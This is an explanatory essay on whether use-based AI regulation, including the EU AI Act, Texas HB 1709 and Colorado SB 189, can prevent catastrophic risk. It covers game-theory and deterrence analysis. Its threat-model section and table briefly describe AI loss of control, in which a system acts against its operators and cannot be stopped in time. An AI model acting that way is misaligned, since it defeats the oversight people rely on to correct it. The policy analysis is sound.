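# Whether use-based regulation of AI can prevent catastrophic and existential risk from general-purpose models

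## What use-based regulation is and what it is asked to prevent

Use-based regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) attaches legal duties to what people and organisations do with AI and leaves them free to build it. For example, an employer that uses software to rank job applicants would have duties because of that use. The main alternative regulates development, for example by requiring tests before release, safety plans or licences. The European Union's AI Act contains both kinds of rules. General-purpose models have made it harder to choose between the two approaches because they can attempt almost any cognitive task, including a few that could help someone kill a great many people.

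### Models and the people around them

An AI model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters or weights, which are set by training on data. A general-purpose model can perform a wide range of tasks that its developer did not individually specify. For example, the same model can draft a contract, find a bug in a program and explain how a virus enters a cell.

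The developer trains the model. The deployer puts it into a product or process, as a bank does when it adds a chatbot to its website, and the user operates it. One company can be all three. Developers also use their own models internally, before or without any public release, which is called internal deployment. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), developers now automate major parts of their own safety and oversight work this way.

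How people access a model matters as much as the roles of those involved. A hosted model stays on its provider's servers, so the provider can log users' requests and cut off their access. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, which anyone can download, run and alter. Nobody can recall the weights once they are published, and users can remove the built-in safeguards fairly easily.

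### Four kinds of rule

Use-based regulation sets rules according to the purpose AI is used for. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives the example of House Bill 1709, which the Texas legislature considered until March 2025. The bill would have required a risk management plan and an impact assessment for any AI system whose decisions could materially affect a consumer's access to a job or to services such as banking, insurance and health care. Developers and distributors would have had these duties as well as the businesses using the systems, but a system's use determined whether they applied.

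Conduct-based law forbids an act, such as fraud or murder, whatever tool the offender uses. People easily confuse it with use-based regulation. Dean Ball, Ramakrishnan's co-author, objected to this confusion in Hyperdimensional's *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation*, a newsletter post from the day in May 2024 when OpenAI presented GPT-4o. He wrote that the two approaches "could not be further apart in practice". In the live demonstration, an OpenAI employee pointed a phone camera at himself, and the model told him what mood he seemed to be in. The AI Act prohibits the use of AI to infer people's emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. An ordinary phone assistant might therefore be unlawful in an office, while a colleague who reads the same face breaks no law. Ball saw no obvious reason to treat the machine differently from the colleague.

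A defender of the ban could reply that software watching every employee all day is different from a colleague's glance. Either way, conduct-based law needs no list of AI applications, while a use-based rule can forbid with AI what is lawful without it and require precautions before anyone is hurt. A year later, in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) distinguished enforcement after the fact, which he thought few people would dispute, from preemptive paperwork for deployers, which he thought legislators overuse. By then he also believed that even a well-designed use-based regime would not be enough for advanced AI.

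In its narrow form, use-based regulation imposes duties on businesses for listed uses. A broader form adds criminal law, liability for damage, and barriers at chokepoints. Chokepoints are steps outside the model that a harmful project must pass and that someone can inspect or refuse, such as an order for synthetic DNA.

Model-based regulation applies to models that have a specified property, such as the amount of computing power used to train them. California's Senate Bill 1047, vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, and a later amendment added a minimum training cost of $100 million. Developers of those models would have had to write safety plans and take reasonable care against "critical harms", which the bill defined as certain outcomes involving mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. CSET's *Regulating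 the AI Frontier* explains that computing power appeals to legislators because it correlates strongly with capability within a given type of model and is fairly simple to measure. Ball and Ramakrishnan pointed out that it is a weak proxy for capability. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model released at about the time of the veto, could outperform many leading models in coding and mathematics, yet it almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold.

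They preferred entity-based regulation, which is triggered by a property of the developer. Under their sample wording, a company would be supervised if it had spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or planned to do so in the current one. The supervision could then cover how the company protects its secrets and watches for sabotage by insiders, neither of which can be learned from a model's properties.

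### The case for regulating use

Perault (2025), in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, compared AI to other tools. If someone attacks another person with a hammer, the law holds the attacker to account, and legislatures don't write a separate code for making hammers. The internet was treated the same way. Developers could build freely on TCP/IP, HTTP and SMTP, the protocols underlying network traffic, websites and e-mail, while people who used them to break the law were held responsible. Perault added that most of the necessary prohibitions already exist, since laws on fraud, deceptive trade practices, civil rights and competition contain no exception for AI. The state may lack the capacity to enforce these laws, so he would spend money on technical training for prosecutors and on getting agencies to share information. He argued that requiring developers to file compliance documents does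 not help convict people who commit fraud.

Perault wrote for Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which invests in technology start-ups, and the compliance costs he objects to would fall on companies of the kind it funds. The firm is open about this interest, and a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* refers to "the founders we invest in". a16z's *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime* likens regulating development to a bank shot in billiards, an indirect attempt at something the state could aim at directly. In a16z's podcast episode *How Should AI Be Regulated*, Perault and two colleagues argued that rules on development are hard to define, easy to evade and likely to go out of date in a field where even the meaning of "AI" keeps shifting. The firm's financial interest is a reason to check these arguments carefully, but it doesn't make them wrong, and someone whose main concern was open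 research made a version of them earlier.

In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Howard (2023) responded to a white paper that proposed safety standards, and possibly licences, for the most advanced models. He argued that the developer of a general-purpose model, like the maker of a computer or a pen, cannot guarantee that nobody will ever do harm with it. The developer could guarantee this only if nobody outside the company had direct access to the model and everyone used a narrow service such as ChatGPT instead. Howard thought this restriction would itself be dangerous, because it would concentrate power in the few organisations with full access.

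He also argued that developing a model cannot be a harmful activity, because a model takes in numbers and returns numbers, and harms nobody until someone connects it to a system that acts in the world. This argument depends heavily on what counts as "use", since developers run their models extensively before they sell them.

Howard therefore wanted to regulate high-risk applications, hold people who misuse the technology liable, and require disclosure whenever someone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure. He also wanted to make the infrastructure itself harder to abuse. If a benchtop DNA printer could produce a dangerous pathogen, he conceded that securing every such printer would be a big job, but argued that it would be a much smaller and less invasive one than restricting all the world's computers. In a later passage, which Willison (2024) quoted on his blog, Howard compared models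 to web browsers, calculators and word processors. He warned that if the makers of such tools are held liable for misuse, only big businesses with well-funded legal teams will be able to make them.

Stoica (2026), in *We don’t imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime*, compares AI to people rather than to tools. Stoica is a computer scientist at Berkeley and executive chairman of Databricks, Anyscale and Arena, so he too has a commercial stake in the field. He observes that everyone is capable of crime, and that the state responds by punishing acts, assigning liability and maintaining oversight. AI agents, he argues, increasingly resemble people in the range of things they may do, so certification before release is a poor guide to what will happen afterwards. A tester cannot foresee what a system will do with a tool invented after the test. Stoica would therefore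 centre regulation on continuous, independent assessment of how systems behave in real use, with heavier obligations for systems with more impact, autonomy and exposure.

None of these writers relies only on the narrow form of use-based regulation, and their opposition to regulating development is less strict than their slogans imply. Stoica keeps pre-release testing as a baseline. The a16z roadmap lists "Punish harmful uses of AI" first among its nine points, but its third point suggests a federal office that would test what models can contribute to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, and whether they can evade human control.

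In *Mapping AI Policy*, a legal primer that takes no side on specific policies, Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) note that the capacity to write phishing e-mails is also the capacity to write honest marketing copy. Those closest to the use can best tell the two apart, and a rule that applies to the use can forbid one application without restricting the others. This requires somebody to have the means to monitor individual uses.

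### Why irreversible harm is a special problem

The comparisons with hammers and with criminals both assume that the harm is limited and that society survives to deal with the offender. Catastrophic risk is the risk of mass casualties or comparable damage from a single event or a linked series of events. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of humanity permanently losing control over its future. A pandemic that killed fifty million people would be catastrophic but not existential, because survivors could still hold an inquiry and change the law.

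A law that acts after harm can compensate victims, deter future offenders and show legislators what they missed. As the harm grows, compensation fails first, because hardly anyone could pay for a million deaths. Lawyers call a defendant "judgment-proof" if they cannot pay the full damages a court could award. Legislators can still learn from a catastrophe, but only after it has happened. Extinction would leave nobody to compensate, punish or teach.

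Curl and Rozenshtein consider prevention more valuable when harm is difficult or impossible to reverse, and perhaps essential when harm happens too fast to remedy, as in a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. But they caution that prevention requires lawmakers to predict harms, and because AI has so many applications, lawmakers may predict badly and forbid too much.

How high a rule's success rate must be also depends on the harm a single failure would cause. A rule that stopped 99 out of every 100 attempts would work very well against credit-card fraud. But if one successful attempt would kill millions, and a hundred independent attempts take place, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent.

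Use-based rules can still help prevent catastrophe. The threat of prison may deter people from acting, and a barrier at a chokepoint can stop a project during its preparation. But both must work before the harm occurs, which is a stricter test than people usually apply to laws against fraud.

### What a use rule needs in order to work

For a rule on use to prevent a catastrophe:

1. The rule has to cover the use.
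2. It has to bind someone whom the authorities can reach.
3. Somebody has to notice the breach.
4. A sanction or a barrier has to take effect before the harm becomes irreversible.

The sequence works well for ordinary fraud. The statute covers deception for gain by any means, and the offender often has a name, an address and a bank account in the country. The victim notices the missing money and complains. The court acts months after the loss, which is soon enough because the offender can sometimes pay the money back. But the complaint and the remedy come only after the harm. Where the harm is mass death, someone has to detect the breach during planning or preparation.

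Each step can fail separately. Curl and Rozenshtein point out that enforcement through the courts requires identifiable defendants within a jurisdiction, and they list actors who do not fit: foreign adversaries, anonymous criminals, autonomous AI systems, and crowds of contributors to a diffuse harm for which no single defendant is responsible. They also want policymakers to ask whether anyone can observe compliance, whether an agency has the authority, expertise and budget to act, and whether the penalty is enough to deter violations. Enforcement can also fail because there are too many violations. Ball imagined AI agents that commit 10,000 successful frauds in a day, all of them illegal but too many for the police to keep up with.

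Regulating a chokepoint puts the legal duty on a supplier rather than on the person planning harm. If a business must screen every order for a dangerous material, the state can easily find who has to comply, and a refused order can stop a plot even if nobody learns the customer's real name. This works only if someone checks that the supplier screens its orders, and if the plot cannot proceed without what the supplier sells.

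### The threats

A threat model is an account of who or what causes a harm, by which steps and with which means. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, including cyberattacks and biological and chemical risks; malfunctions, including loss of control; and systemic risks, including risks to human autonomy. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions in ways they cannot promptly stop. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) describes it as the point at which developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. Following the 2025 edition of the safety report, that paper also distinguishes passive loss of control, in which people hand important decisions to AI systems because competitors are doing so or because they trust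 the results. The table lists this gradual process separately, as cumulative loss of human influence, because its cause differs from that of a system defying its operators.

The last two items on the list are theft and the seizure of power. Howard stressed that a model is only a set of numbers, which a thief can copy. Ball and Ramakrishnan also worried about a foreign adversary stealing a developer's training methods.

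| Threat model | Who or what causes the harm | How the harm comes about |
|---|---|---|
| Biological misuse | A person, group or state that wants to spread disease | A model helps them to design, obtain or produce a pathogen, which they release |
| Cyber misuse | Criminals, lone attackers or states | A model finds and exploits flaws in software, and the attack disables services on which lives depend |
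| Loss of control | An AI system | The system acts against its operators' intentions, and they cannot stop it in time |
| Theft of models | A foreign state, a criminal group or an insider | The thief copies the weights or the training methods and runs a powerful model without the developer's safeguards |
| Seizure of power | A small group in a company, an army or a government | AI does work for which the group would otherwise need many willing people, and the group takes lasting control of a state |
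| Cumulative loss of human influence | Many organisations, none of which intends the outcome | They hand decisions to AI one by one until people can no longer take them back |

One event can involve several of these risks, as when someone steals a model to use in a cyberattack. Biological and cyber misuse require someone who intends harm, but loss of control does not. Human influence could also decline gradually through decisions that were each lawful and seemed sensible to the people making them.

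## Listing uses in advance and binding the businesses that deploy AI

Legislators who regulate AI by use usually begin by listing the uses they consider risky. A business that puts AI to a listed use takes on duties before its system has harmed anyone, and the authorities then have an identifiable company whose records they can inspect. This approach suits hiring and lending well. It can prevent a catastrophe only if legislators can name the dangerous use in advance and those who pursue it are businesses that the law can bind.

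### The European Union's list

Under the AI Act, a system's intended purpose determines its risk category, and the category determines the duties that apply. The provider, meaning the company that puts the system on the market, declares that purpose. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, a system can become "high-risk" through a use listed in Annex III of the Act or by being part of a product that product safety law already covers. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services as examples of the fields in Annex III. The annex also covers safety components in the supply of water, gas and electricity, probably the entry most relevant to mass harm.

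Software for ranking job applicants, for example, is high-risk because employment is on the list. Before selling it, a company must complete a conformity assessment, which Stoica describes as documentation that the system meets requirements for accuracy, robustness and data governance, judged against its intended purpose. The employer who buys the software also has duties, such as assigning a competent person to oversee it. A national authority supervises both companies and can order the software off the market.

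None of these high-risk duties apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force less than a week earlier (Cooley, 2026). It postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The Omnibus also lengthened the Act's list of prohibited practices. From 2 December 2026, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS, nobody may sell or use AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their explicit consent, or that generate material depicting child sexual abuse. So legislators can add to the list when they learn of a new harm. But if they learned about AI-assisted pandemics only when the first one happened, it could kill millions of people before they amended the list.

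### Models without an intended purpose

The European Commission published its original proposal in April 2021, when most commercial AI systems did one job. The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, considers regulation by use case sensible for such systems, because lawmakers could set higher standards for the riskiest uses. A model that drafts contracts and explains virology has no single purpose to declare. Its developer could truthfully say it had no plans for the model to rank job applicants or treat patients, and the 2021 proposal had no separate rules for such a developer.

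Moving the duties downstream created a different problem, because a start-up that built a hiring tool on another company's model would have had to vouch for the governance of training data it had never seen. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, while the Parliament and the member states were still working on the text, and the final Act kept the list of uses but added duties for the providers of general-purpose models. If an employer puts a general-purpose system to a high-risk use that the original provider did not intend, the Act treats the employer as the provider of a high-risk system.

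Jérémie Harris made a similar objection to Canadian legislators, in testimony published on openparliament.ca. He said nobody could count the end uses of a tool like ChatGPT, which might help with health care today and space exploration tomorrow. He called regulating such a model use by use a "losing game of whac-a-mole". He said this only about the more extreme risks, so his argument still allows for rules on hiring software.

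### Texas and the meaning of "decision"

American legislators focused on which decisions a system influenced rather than what it was for. Texas House Bill 1709, the *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, defined a "consequential decision" as one that significantly affects whether a consumer can get something, what it costs or on what conditions, in any of thirteen areas, including parole, schooling, insurance, housing and voting. An AI system was high-risk if it was a "substantial factor" in such a decision.

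Developers, distributors and deployers of high-risk systems had to take reasonable care to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination. Developers had to give each deployer a written report on the system's limits and proper use. Deployers had to write an impact assessment every year and suspend any system they had reason to think broke the rules.

Ball and Ramakrishnan objected that this definition of a decision would also cover the many small choices that lead up to a large one. A general-purpose system can contribute to any of these small choices. In their example, a small business that advertises a job on social media might have to write an impact assessment because the platform's algorithm "decides" who sees the advertisement. They thought the same could apply even to an employer who asks a language model to help draft the job description.

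The bill's text supports them less than they suggest. It exempted small businesses. It also required a "substantial factor" to be likely to alter the outcome and to weigh more heavily than any other factor. Help with a job description would hardly outweigh the applicants' qualifications. But part of the objection still holds for a large employer. Choosing who sees an advertisement affects who can apply, and the algorithm outweighs every other factor in that choice. A court could reasonably have called that choice a consequential decision in its own right.

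The bill's exemptions also removed nothing from its scope. It exempted calculators, spell-checkers, spreadsheets and chatbots that only give information under an acceptable use policy, but each exemption lapsed if the technology became a substantial factor in a consequential decision, which was already the definition of a high-risk system. Its definition of a consumer excluded anyone acting in a commercial or employment context, which fits badly with a list that includes employment.

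In an essay that the Foundation for American Innovation republished, Ball complained that deployers would need an impact assessment for every discrete use and would have to update it after each substantial modification, which he said happens almost monthly with leading language models. The requirement would have been softened by letting one assessment cover a set of comparable systems and by counting a modification as substantial only if it reasonably increased the risk of discrimination. Someone would still have had to check every update for that risk. Ball and Ramakrishnan expected such burdens to push decisions about AI up to senior management, which they thought would slow the decentralised experimentation that usually benefits new general-purpose technologies.

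Pluribus News reported that the bill's sponsor overhauled it in March 2025 after criticism from business and free-market groups. The replacement, House Bill 149, became law on 22 June 2025, according to AGORA's *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act (2025 Update) (HB 149)* (2025).

For catastrophic risk, the subject of the paperwork matters more than its cost. The duty of care in HB 1709 concerned discrimination, so a developer could have met that duty while its model helped someone plan a chemical attack.

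### Colorado's two laws

The Texas bill borrowed heavily from Colorado's Senate Bill 205, passed in May 2024. Marmor, Serafino and Sisto (2026), in *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law*, call SB 205 the first American law to impose broad obligations on developers and deployers of high-risk AI. It never took effect. Legislators postponed its start from February to 30 June 2026, as Lowenstein Sandler recounts, and President Trump criticised it in an executive order in December 2025. The developer xAI challenged it in court in April 2026, with support from the US Department of Justice. On 27 April a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement, according to Scace (2026), in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*.

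On 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, Senate Bill 189. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) records votes of 34 to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House. Robert Rodriguez, the Senate majority leader and a sponsor of SB 189, told CBS News that the law it replaced was "pretty aggressive". SB 189 applies from 1 January 2027, although xAI's lawsuit could delay it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

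SB 189 covers technology that processes personal data and "materially influences" decisions about education, employment, housing, financial services, insurance, health care or essential government services. It is broader than its predecessor in one respect. Marmor and colleagues note that it could apply even to a simple program that checks whether an answer falls within an acceptable range. But it requires much less of deployers, dropping the duty of reasonable care against discrimination, mandatory risk management programmes and annual impact assessments. Deployers must tell people that they use the technology and explain its role after an adverse decision. People can then correct wrong data and ask for human review, to the extent that review is commercially reasonable.

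The right to human review offers some protection against the cumulative loss of human influence. The reviewer must have authority to override the system, consider the primary evidence and not simply default to the system's output, so someone in the organisation remains able to make the decision. However, a review happens only when somebody complains about an adverse result. Hardly anyone will ask for a review of a loan they received, so a bank could leave all its approvals to software and still comply.

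Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give a company sixty days to correct a violation before taking action, unless the company acted knowingly or repeatedly. Sixty days is reasonable for a missing notice. It would be far too long for a use that could kill people in the meantime, but Colorado's list includes no such use.

SB 189 also limits developers' duties to systems they marketed, or contracted to supply, for consequential decisions, and it does not hold them liable for deployers' "off-label" uses. A developer that sells a general assistant and never mentions hiring therefore has no duties when an employer uses it to rank applicants. That may be fair because the employer knows the job and the candidates, but the employer usually cannot fix the model.

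### One model, three users

Suppose a developer sells access to a hosted model as a general assistant. A large employer uses it to rank job applicants, a hospital uses it to decide which patients to treat first, and an anonymous person uses it to plan the release of a pathogen. The table shows who would have duties because of each use, treating HB 1709 as first introduced in the Texas legislature.

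| User | EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Texas HB 1709 | Colorado SB 189 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large employer | The employer, which counts as a provider because it changed the system's purpose | The employer, and probably the developer | The employer |
| Hospital | The hospital, if Annex III lists the use or the system is part of a regulated product | The hospital, and probably the developer | Hardly anyone, because most hospitals are largely exempt |
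| Anonymous person | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |

The employer is the easy case because all three laws cover it. The hospital shows how exemptions can narrow a list of regulated uses. Colorado largely exempts health-care organisations covered by HIPAA, the federal medical privacy law, except when they make employment decisions. A hospital could therefore have duties under the Colorado law when it uses a model to hire a nurse, but almost none when it uses the same model to decide which patient the nurse sees first. Legislators presumably thought existing health-care rules would cover the rest. A listed-use law can rely on other regulators in this way, as long as they actually monitor the AI.

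These rules don't cover the anonymous person, for two reasons. No list includes growing a pathogen, and most of the duties are written for businesses that keep records and respond to inquiries. Under the AI Act, the developer still has separate duties as the provider of a general-purpose model, but these apply whether or not anyone misuses the model. Criminal law also applies, and it doesn't require a list of AI uses.

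Legislators could add the missing entry to the list of uses. In *IEEE Spectrum* in February 2026, deVadoss proposed sorting uses into five tiers, with hazardous dual-use functions at the top. A dual-use function can serve both legitimate and harmful ends, as when the same method helps to make a vaccine or a weapon. A top tier would help with organisations that work openly, such as a laboratory that wants AI to design proteins and is willing to accept conditions. An anonymous person would have no reason to declare which tier their project belongs to. Someone else would have to notice the project, and listing the use would not make that easier.

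### Whether anyone can foresee the uses

Ball and Ramakrishnan also argued that a use-based scheme requires legislators to identify the main risks of each use in advance. They doubted that legislators could, since general-purpose models keep gaining abilities and may open up new kinds of scientific, commercial and military activity. Most legislators are generalists with little time to study AI. Any list they write today will also reflect current assumptions about how people should work, and may forbid better ways of working that nobody has thought of yet.

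Stoica's argument against testing is nearly the same, except that it concerns what testers can foresee rather than what legislators can. He counted the AI Act among the laws that make this mistake, whereas Ball and Ramakrishnan cited it as an example of how onerous use-based regulation can be. Both descriptions are correct because a use triggers the high-risk duties, but the provider must meet many of them before the use begins. The Act therefore requires legislators to foresee the use and providers to foresee its context.

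The objection is weaker for catastrophes, because legislators need to foresee only the few kinds of use that could kill a great many people, rather than millions of uses. Governments worried about some of these, such as biological weapons and attacks on power grids, long before language models existed. Legislators can also define a harm by its outcome and leave the method open, as California's SB 1047 did with "critical harms". Such a definition would cover methods of attack that nobody had imagined.

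A law that defines uses by their outcome, though, gives an ordinary deployer very little guidance. A logistics company does not intend mass casualties, and a law requiring it to avoid them would not specify which of its AI uses to examine. A specific list of uses gives better guidance but misses new ones. Texas tried a broad definition, which led to an argument about job advertisements.

Foreseeing the use matters most when no human plans the harm. A list sorts AI systems by what people want them to do, but if a system acts against its operators' intentions, the danger depends on what it can do and what it has access to. Its official task might be bookkeeping, which a legislator could hardly put on a high-risk list, because then almost every office task would belong there too.

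Stoica's version is also limited, because a test can show that a model is dangerous in one context even though it cannot show that the model will be safe in every future one. If a model guides a tester through producing a toxin, nobody needs to know every tool that companies will later connect to it to conclude that it is dangerous. His preferred remedy, continuously assessing systems in real use, requires less prediction, but it works only if the first signs of trouble appear early enough for someone to act on them.

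### How rules for deployers can make a model less safe

Even where a listed-use law binds the right businesses, it may change the behaviour of the developer it leaves alone. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, studied this with game theory, the mathematics of decisions in which each party's best choice depends on what the others do. Their model has a generalist, which creates a general-purpose AI model, and a specialist, which adapts it for a particular field such as medicine. A regulator sets the rules in advance. The game then runs as follows:

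1. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety, or floor, for the generalist, the specialist or both.
2. The two companies agree how to divide the revenue. The generalist's share is δ, a number between 0 and 1.
3. The generalist brings the technology to a safety level β₀, or drops out.
4. The specialist brings it to a final safety level β₁, which cannot be lower than β₀, or drops out.
5. The product earns revenue of rβ₁, where r is what customers pay for each unit of safety, and the companies divide it.

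If either company drops out, both get nothing. Otherwise their payoffs are:

- Generalist: δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²
- Specialist: (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

The constants c₀ and c₁ determine how expensive safety is for each company. Cost rises with the square of the amount of safety, so each additional unit costs more than the one before. Sharing the work between the two companies is therefore cheaper than having one do it all.

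A rule can backfire in the simple case where r, c₀ and c₁ all equal 1 and the companies split the revenue equally. Without regulation, each company contributes 0.25, so the product reaches a safety level of 0.5. The generalist earns 0.25, half the revenue, and spends 0.25² on safety, which leaves it 0.1875.

Suppose the regulator requires the specialist's product to reach a safety level of 0.49 and requires nothing of the generalist. The generalist can then stop investing in safety, which leaves the specialist to supply the whole 0.49 at a cost of 0.2401. The specialist's half of the revenue is 0.245, so it still makes a tiny profit and stays in business. The generalist also receives 0.245 and, with no safety costs, is better off than before. The rule was supposed to raise the product's safety, but it has lowered it from 0.5 to 0.49.

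With these numbers, any floor between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers the product's safety to that floor, a reduction of at most a quarter. A floor below 0.375 changes nothing, because the generalist does better by investing as before. A floor above 0.5 cannot reduce safety. Laufer and colleagues proved that every game of this type in which both companies receive some of the revenue has a floor below the unregulated level that reduces safety.

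The revenue split need not stay equal. In the proof's worked example, the companies bargain after learning of the 0.49 floor and choose the split that maximises their combined payoff. The generalist then takes about 88 per cent of the revenue, the specialist makes no profit, and the product again ends up at 0.49.

Laufer and colleagues also gave an example with one generalist and three specialists, in which the companies invest in both performance and safety. A safety floor of 1.2 for the specialists alone made the products less safe in two of the three fields and lowered total safety across the fields. Regulating only the generalist improved safety slightly in all three. When the regulator set a floor of 0.8 for the generalist and 1.2 for the specialists, the floors no longer backfired, and the least safe product became safer. These numbers have no real-world unit, so they can't be matched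 to the requirements of an actual law.

Regulating both companies can make both richer. In the simple case above, floors of 0.5 for the generalist and 1 for the specialist double the product's safety and raise each company's payoff from 0.1875 to 0.25. The companies could not rely on a private promise instead, because once the generalist had invested, the specialist would earn more by contributing less than it had promised. The law makes the promise credible, which may be one reason companies sometimes ask for regulation.

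### What the result depends on

The backfiring depends on several assumptions, most importantly that safety is a single quantity that either company can add to, so the specialist can make up for what the generalist leaves out. Real specialists often can't do this. A firm that rents a model through the internet can filter its answers but cannot retrain it to remove dangerous knowledge. If the generalist cut its investment and the specialist could not compensate, the specialist would fail to meet the floor, and the generalist would lose the revenue too.

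The model also assumes that customers pay for safety, so the generalist invests in it without any law. Otherwise, there would be no voluntary investment for a weak rule to displace. In the model, companies always comply, and the generalist pays no damages and suffers no loss of reputation apart from the lower revenue. The result also depends on the floor being lower than the level of safety the market would have produced anyway, so it is no argument against strict rules for deployers. Colorado's SB 189 doesn't fit the model neatly, since it mostly requires notices and reviews and sets no level of safety. Laufer and colleagues tested the idea with equations and simulations, and it remains an open question whether any real developer has responded to a law in this way.

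Every player in the model is a company that earns less when its product is less safe, and none wants to cause harm, so the result does not show whether rules on use would stop a terrorist. It may still matter indirectly for malicious use. In the equal-split case, the finished product's safety falls by only 0.01, but the safety of the generalist's own model falls from 0.25 to zero. The generalist also put all its money into performance in a set of simulations where only the specialist had to meet a safety floor. A malicious user who went straight to the general-purpose model would find no safeguards.

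That inference goes further than the paper, and it depends on how the companies bargain. In the example where they renegotiate the split, the generalist's contribution falls only from 0.25 to 0.245. But if the law places safety duties on deployers alone, the safeguards in the underlying model will depend on the developer's conscience, its customers and its fear of being sued.

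## Deterring malicious users by punishment and liability

Lists of business uses don't cover anonymous attackers, but the criminal law does, and victims can sue. Perault's comparison with hammers assumes that the threat of punishment deters most people. Whether it would stop those who want to use a general-purpose model to kill thousands depends on how many of them there are and what they expect to happen to them.

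### When the threat of punishment works

Economists treat deterrence as a comparison of gains and losses. Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of Public Law Enforcement and Criminal Law*, assumed an offender who commits an act only if the benefit exceeds the expected sanction. In symbols, the offender refrains when

p × S > G

where p is the chance of punishment, S is its severity and G is the gain, with S and G in the same unit. Suppose a hacker would accept two years in prison in return for what they expect to steal, and the sentence is twenty years. The law deters them if they put the chance of serving it above 10 per cent.

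Legislators can partly make up for a low chance of punishment (p) by making the punishment more severe (S). This may deter people more than the formula implies, because most people dislike risk. Shavell pointed out that a cautious person fears a 20 per cent chance of losing $1,000 more than a 40 per cent chance of losing $500, although both cost $200 on average.

Many countries already give their harshest sentence for a single murder, so they can't increase the penalty for mass killing. Even the certainty of being caught won't deter someone who wants the outcome more than their own life or freedom.

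The threat of punishment does little to deter an attacker who expects to die. Officers of a hostile state, or criminals in a country that won't extradite them, can expect almost no chance of being punished. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly expanded its bioweapons programme, and the treaty provided no inspectors to detect the violation. Attackers who expect to stay anonymous are also hard to deter, even if they are wrong, because deterrence depends on how likely they think punishment is.

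Identifying a suspect can take years. The anthrax letters mailed in the United States in 2001 killed five people, and the FBI took almost seven years to settle on its final suspect, a government scientist. He killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him.

The condition also assumes that a person chose the act, so it doesn't settle whether a developer can be punished for what its AI agents do.

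### Severe penalties and rare arrests

American law punishes biological weapons offenses about as harshly as it can. Under section 175 of the federal criminal code, anyone who develops, acquires or possesses a biological agent for use as a weapon can go to prison for life. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows a life sentence for a hacker who knowingly or recklessly causes a death by damaging computers. Both laws already cover attacks carried out with AI.

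For computer crime, the weak term in the inequality is p, the probability of punishment. Third Way, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2018 that about 3 in every 1,000 reported cyber incidents led to an arrest, and thought the true share was lower because many victims never report the crime. At that rate, even if every arrest led to a twenty-year sentence, the expected punishment would be about 22 days per incident.

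That estimate is old and rough, and mostly reflects ordinary crime. Police would search much harder for someone who had killed thousands of people by shutting down a power grid. According to Shavell's figures from around 2000, about 8 per cent of reported thefts in the United States led to imprisonment, compared with about 42 per cent of murders. A 42 per cent chance of life in prison should deter nearly anyone who wants to enjoy the proceeds of a crime. Such people also have little reason to start a pandemic, which might kill them and their families. The people the law most needs to deter from mass killing are therefore unlikely to resemble the average cybercriminal.

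Biological attacks have been rare, but it is hard to know how much of this is due to the law. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to spread botulinum toxin and anthrax in the early 1990s and failed for technical reasons. It then released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Japan had the death penalty throughout, so in this case the difficulty of the biology seems to have protected people better than the threat of punishment did. If a model removed some of that difficulty, the law would have to deter people who would otherwise have failed for technical reasons.

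### The arithmetic of many capable people

Even if each person is very unlikely to attack, the overall risk becomes large when enough people are able to. Let q be the chance that one capable person successfully carries out a catastrophic attack in a given year. If n such people act independently, the chance of at least one successful attack that year is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. The table uses an illustrative q of one in a million.

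| Capable people | Chance of a successful attack in one year | Chance over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 10% |
| 100,000 | 10% | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | More than 99.9% |

A model could increase n by giving amateurs knowledge that only specialists used to have, and it could increase q for the specialists. Punishment can reduce only q. With a million capable people, the law would have to prevent about 99 of every 100 attacks that would otherwise succeed to bring the yearly chance of a successful attack down to 1 per cent, and those who still attack would be the people least afraid of punishment.

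Independence means that one person's decision or success is unrelated to anyone else's. Real attackers copy each other, share ideologies and run into the same obstacles. If their attacks tend to cluster, more years will pass without an attack, but the years with attacks will have more of them. The 1 per cent figure for 10,000 people still holds as an upper limit, because the yearly chance can never exceed n × q however closely the attackers are linked. For a million people that limit is 100 per cent, so the 63 per cent figure depends heavily on assuming independence.

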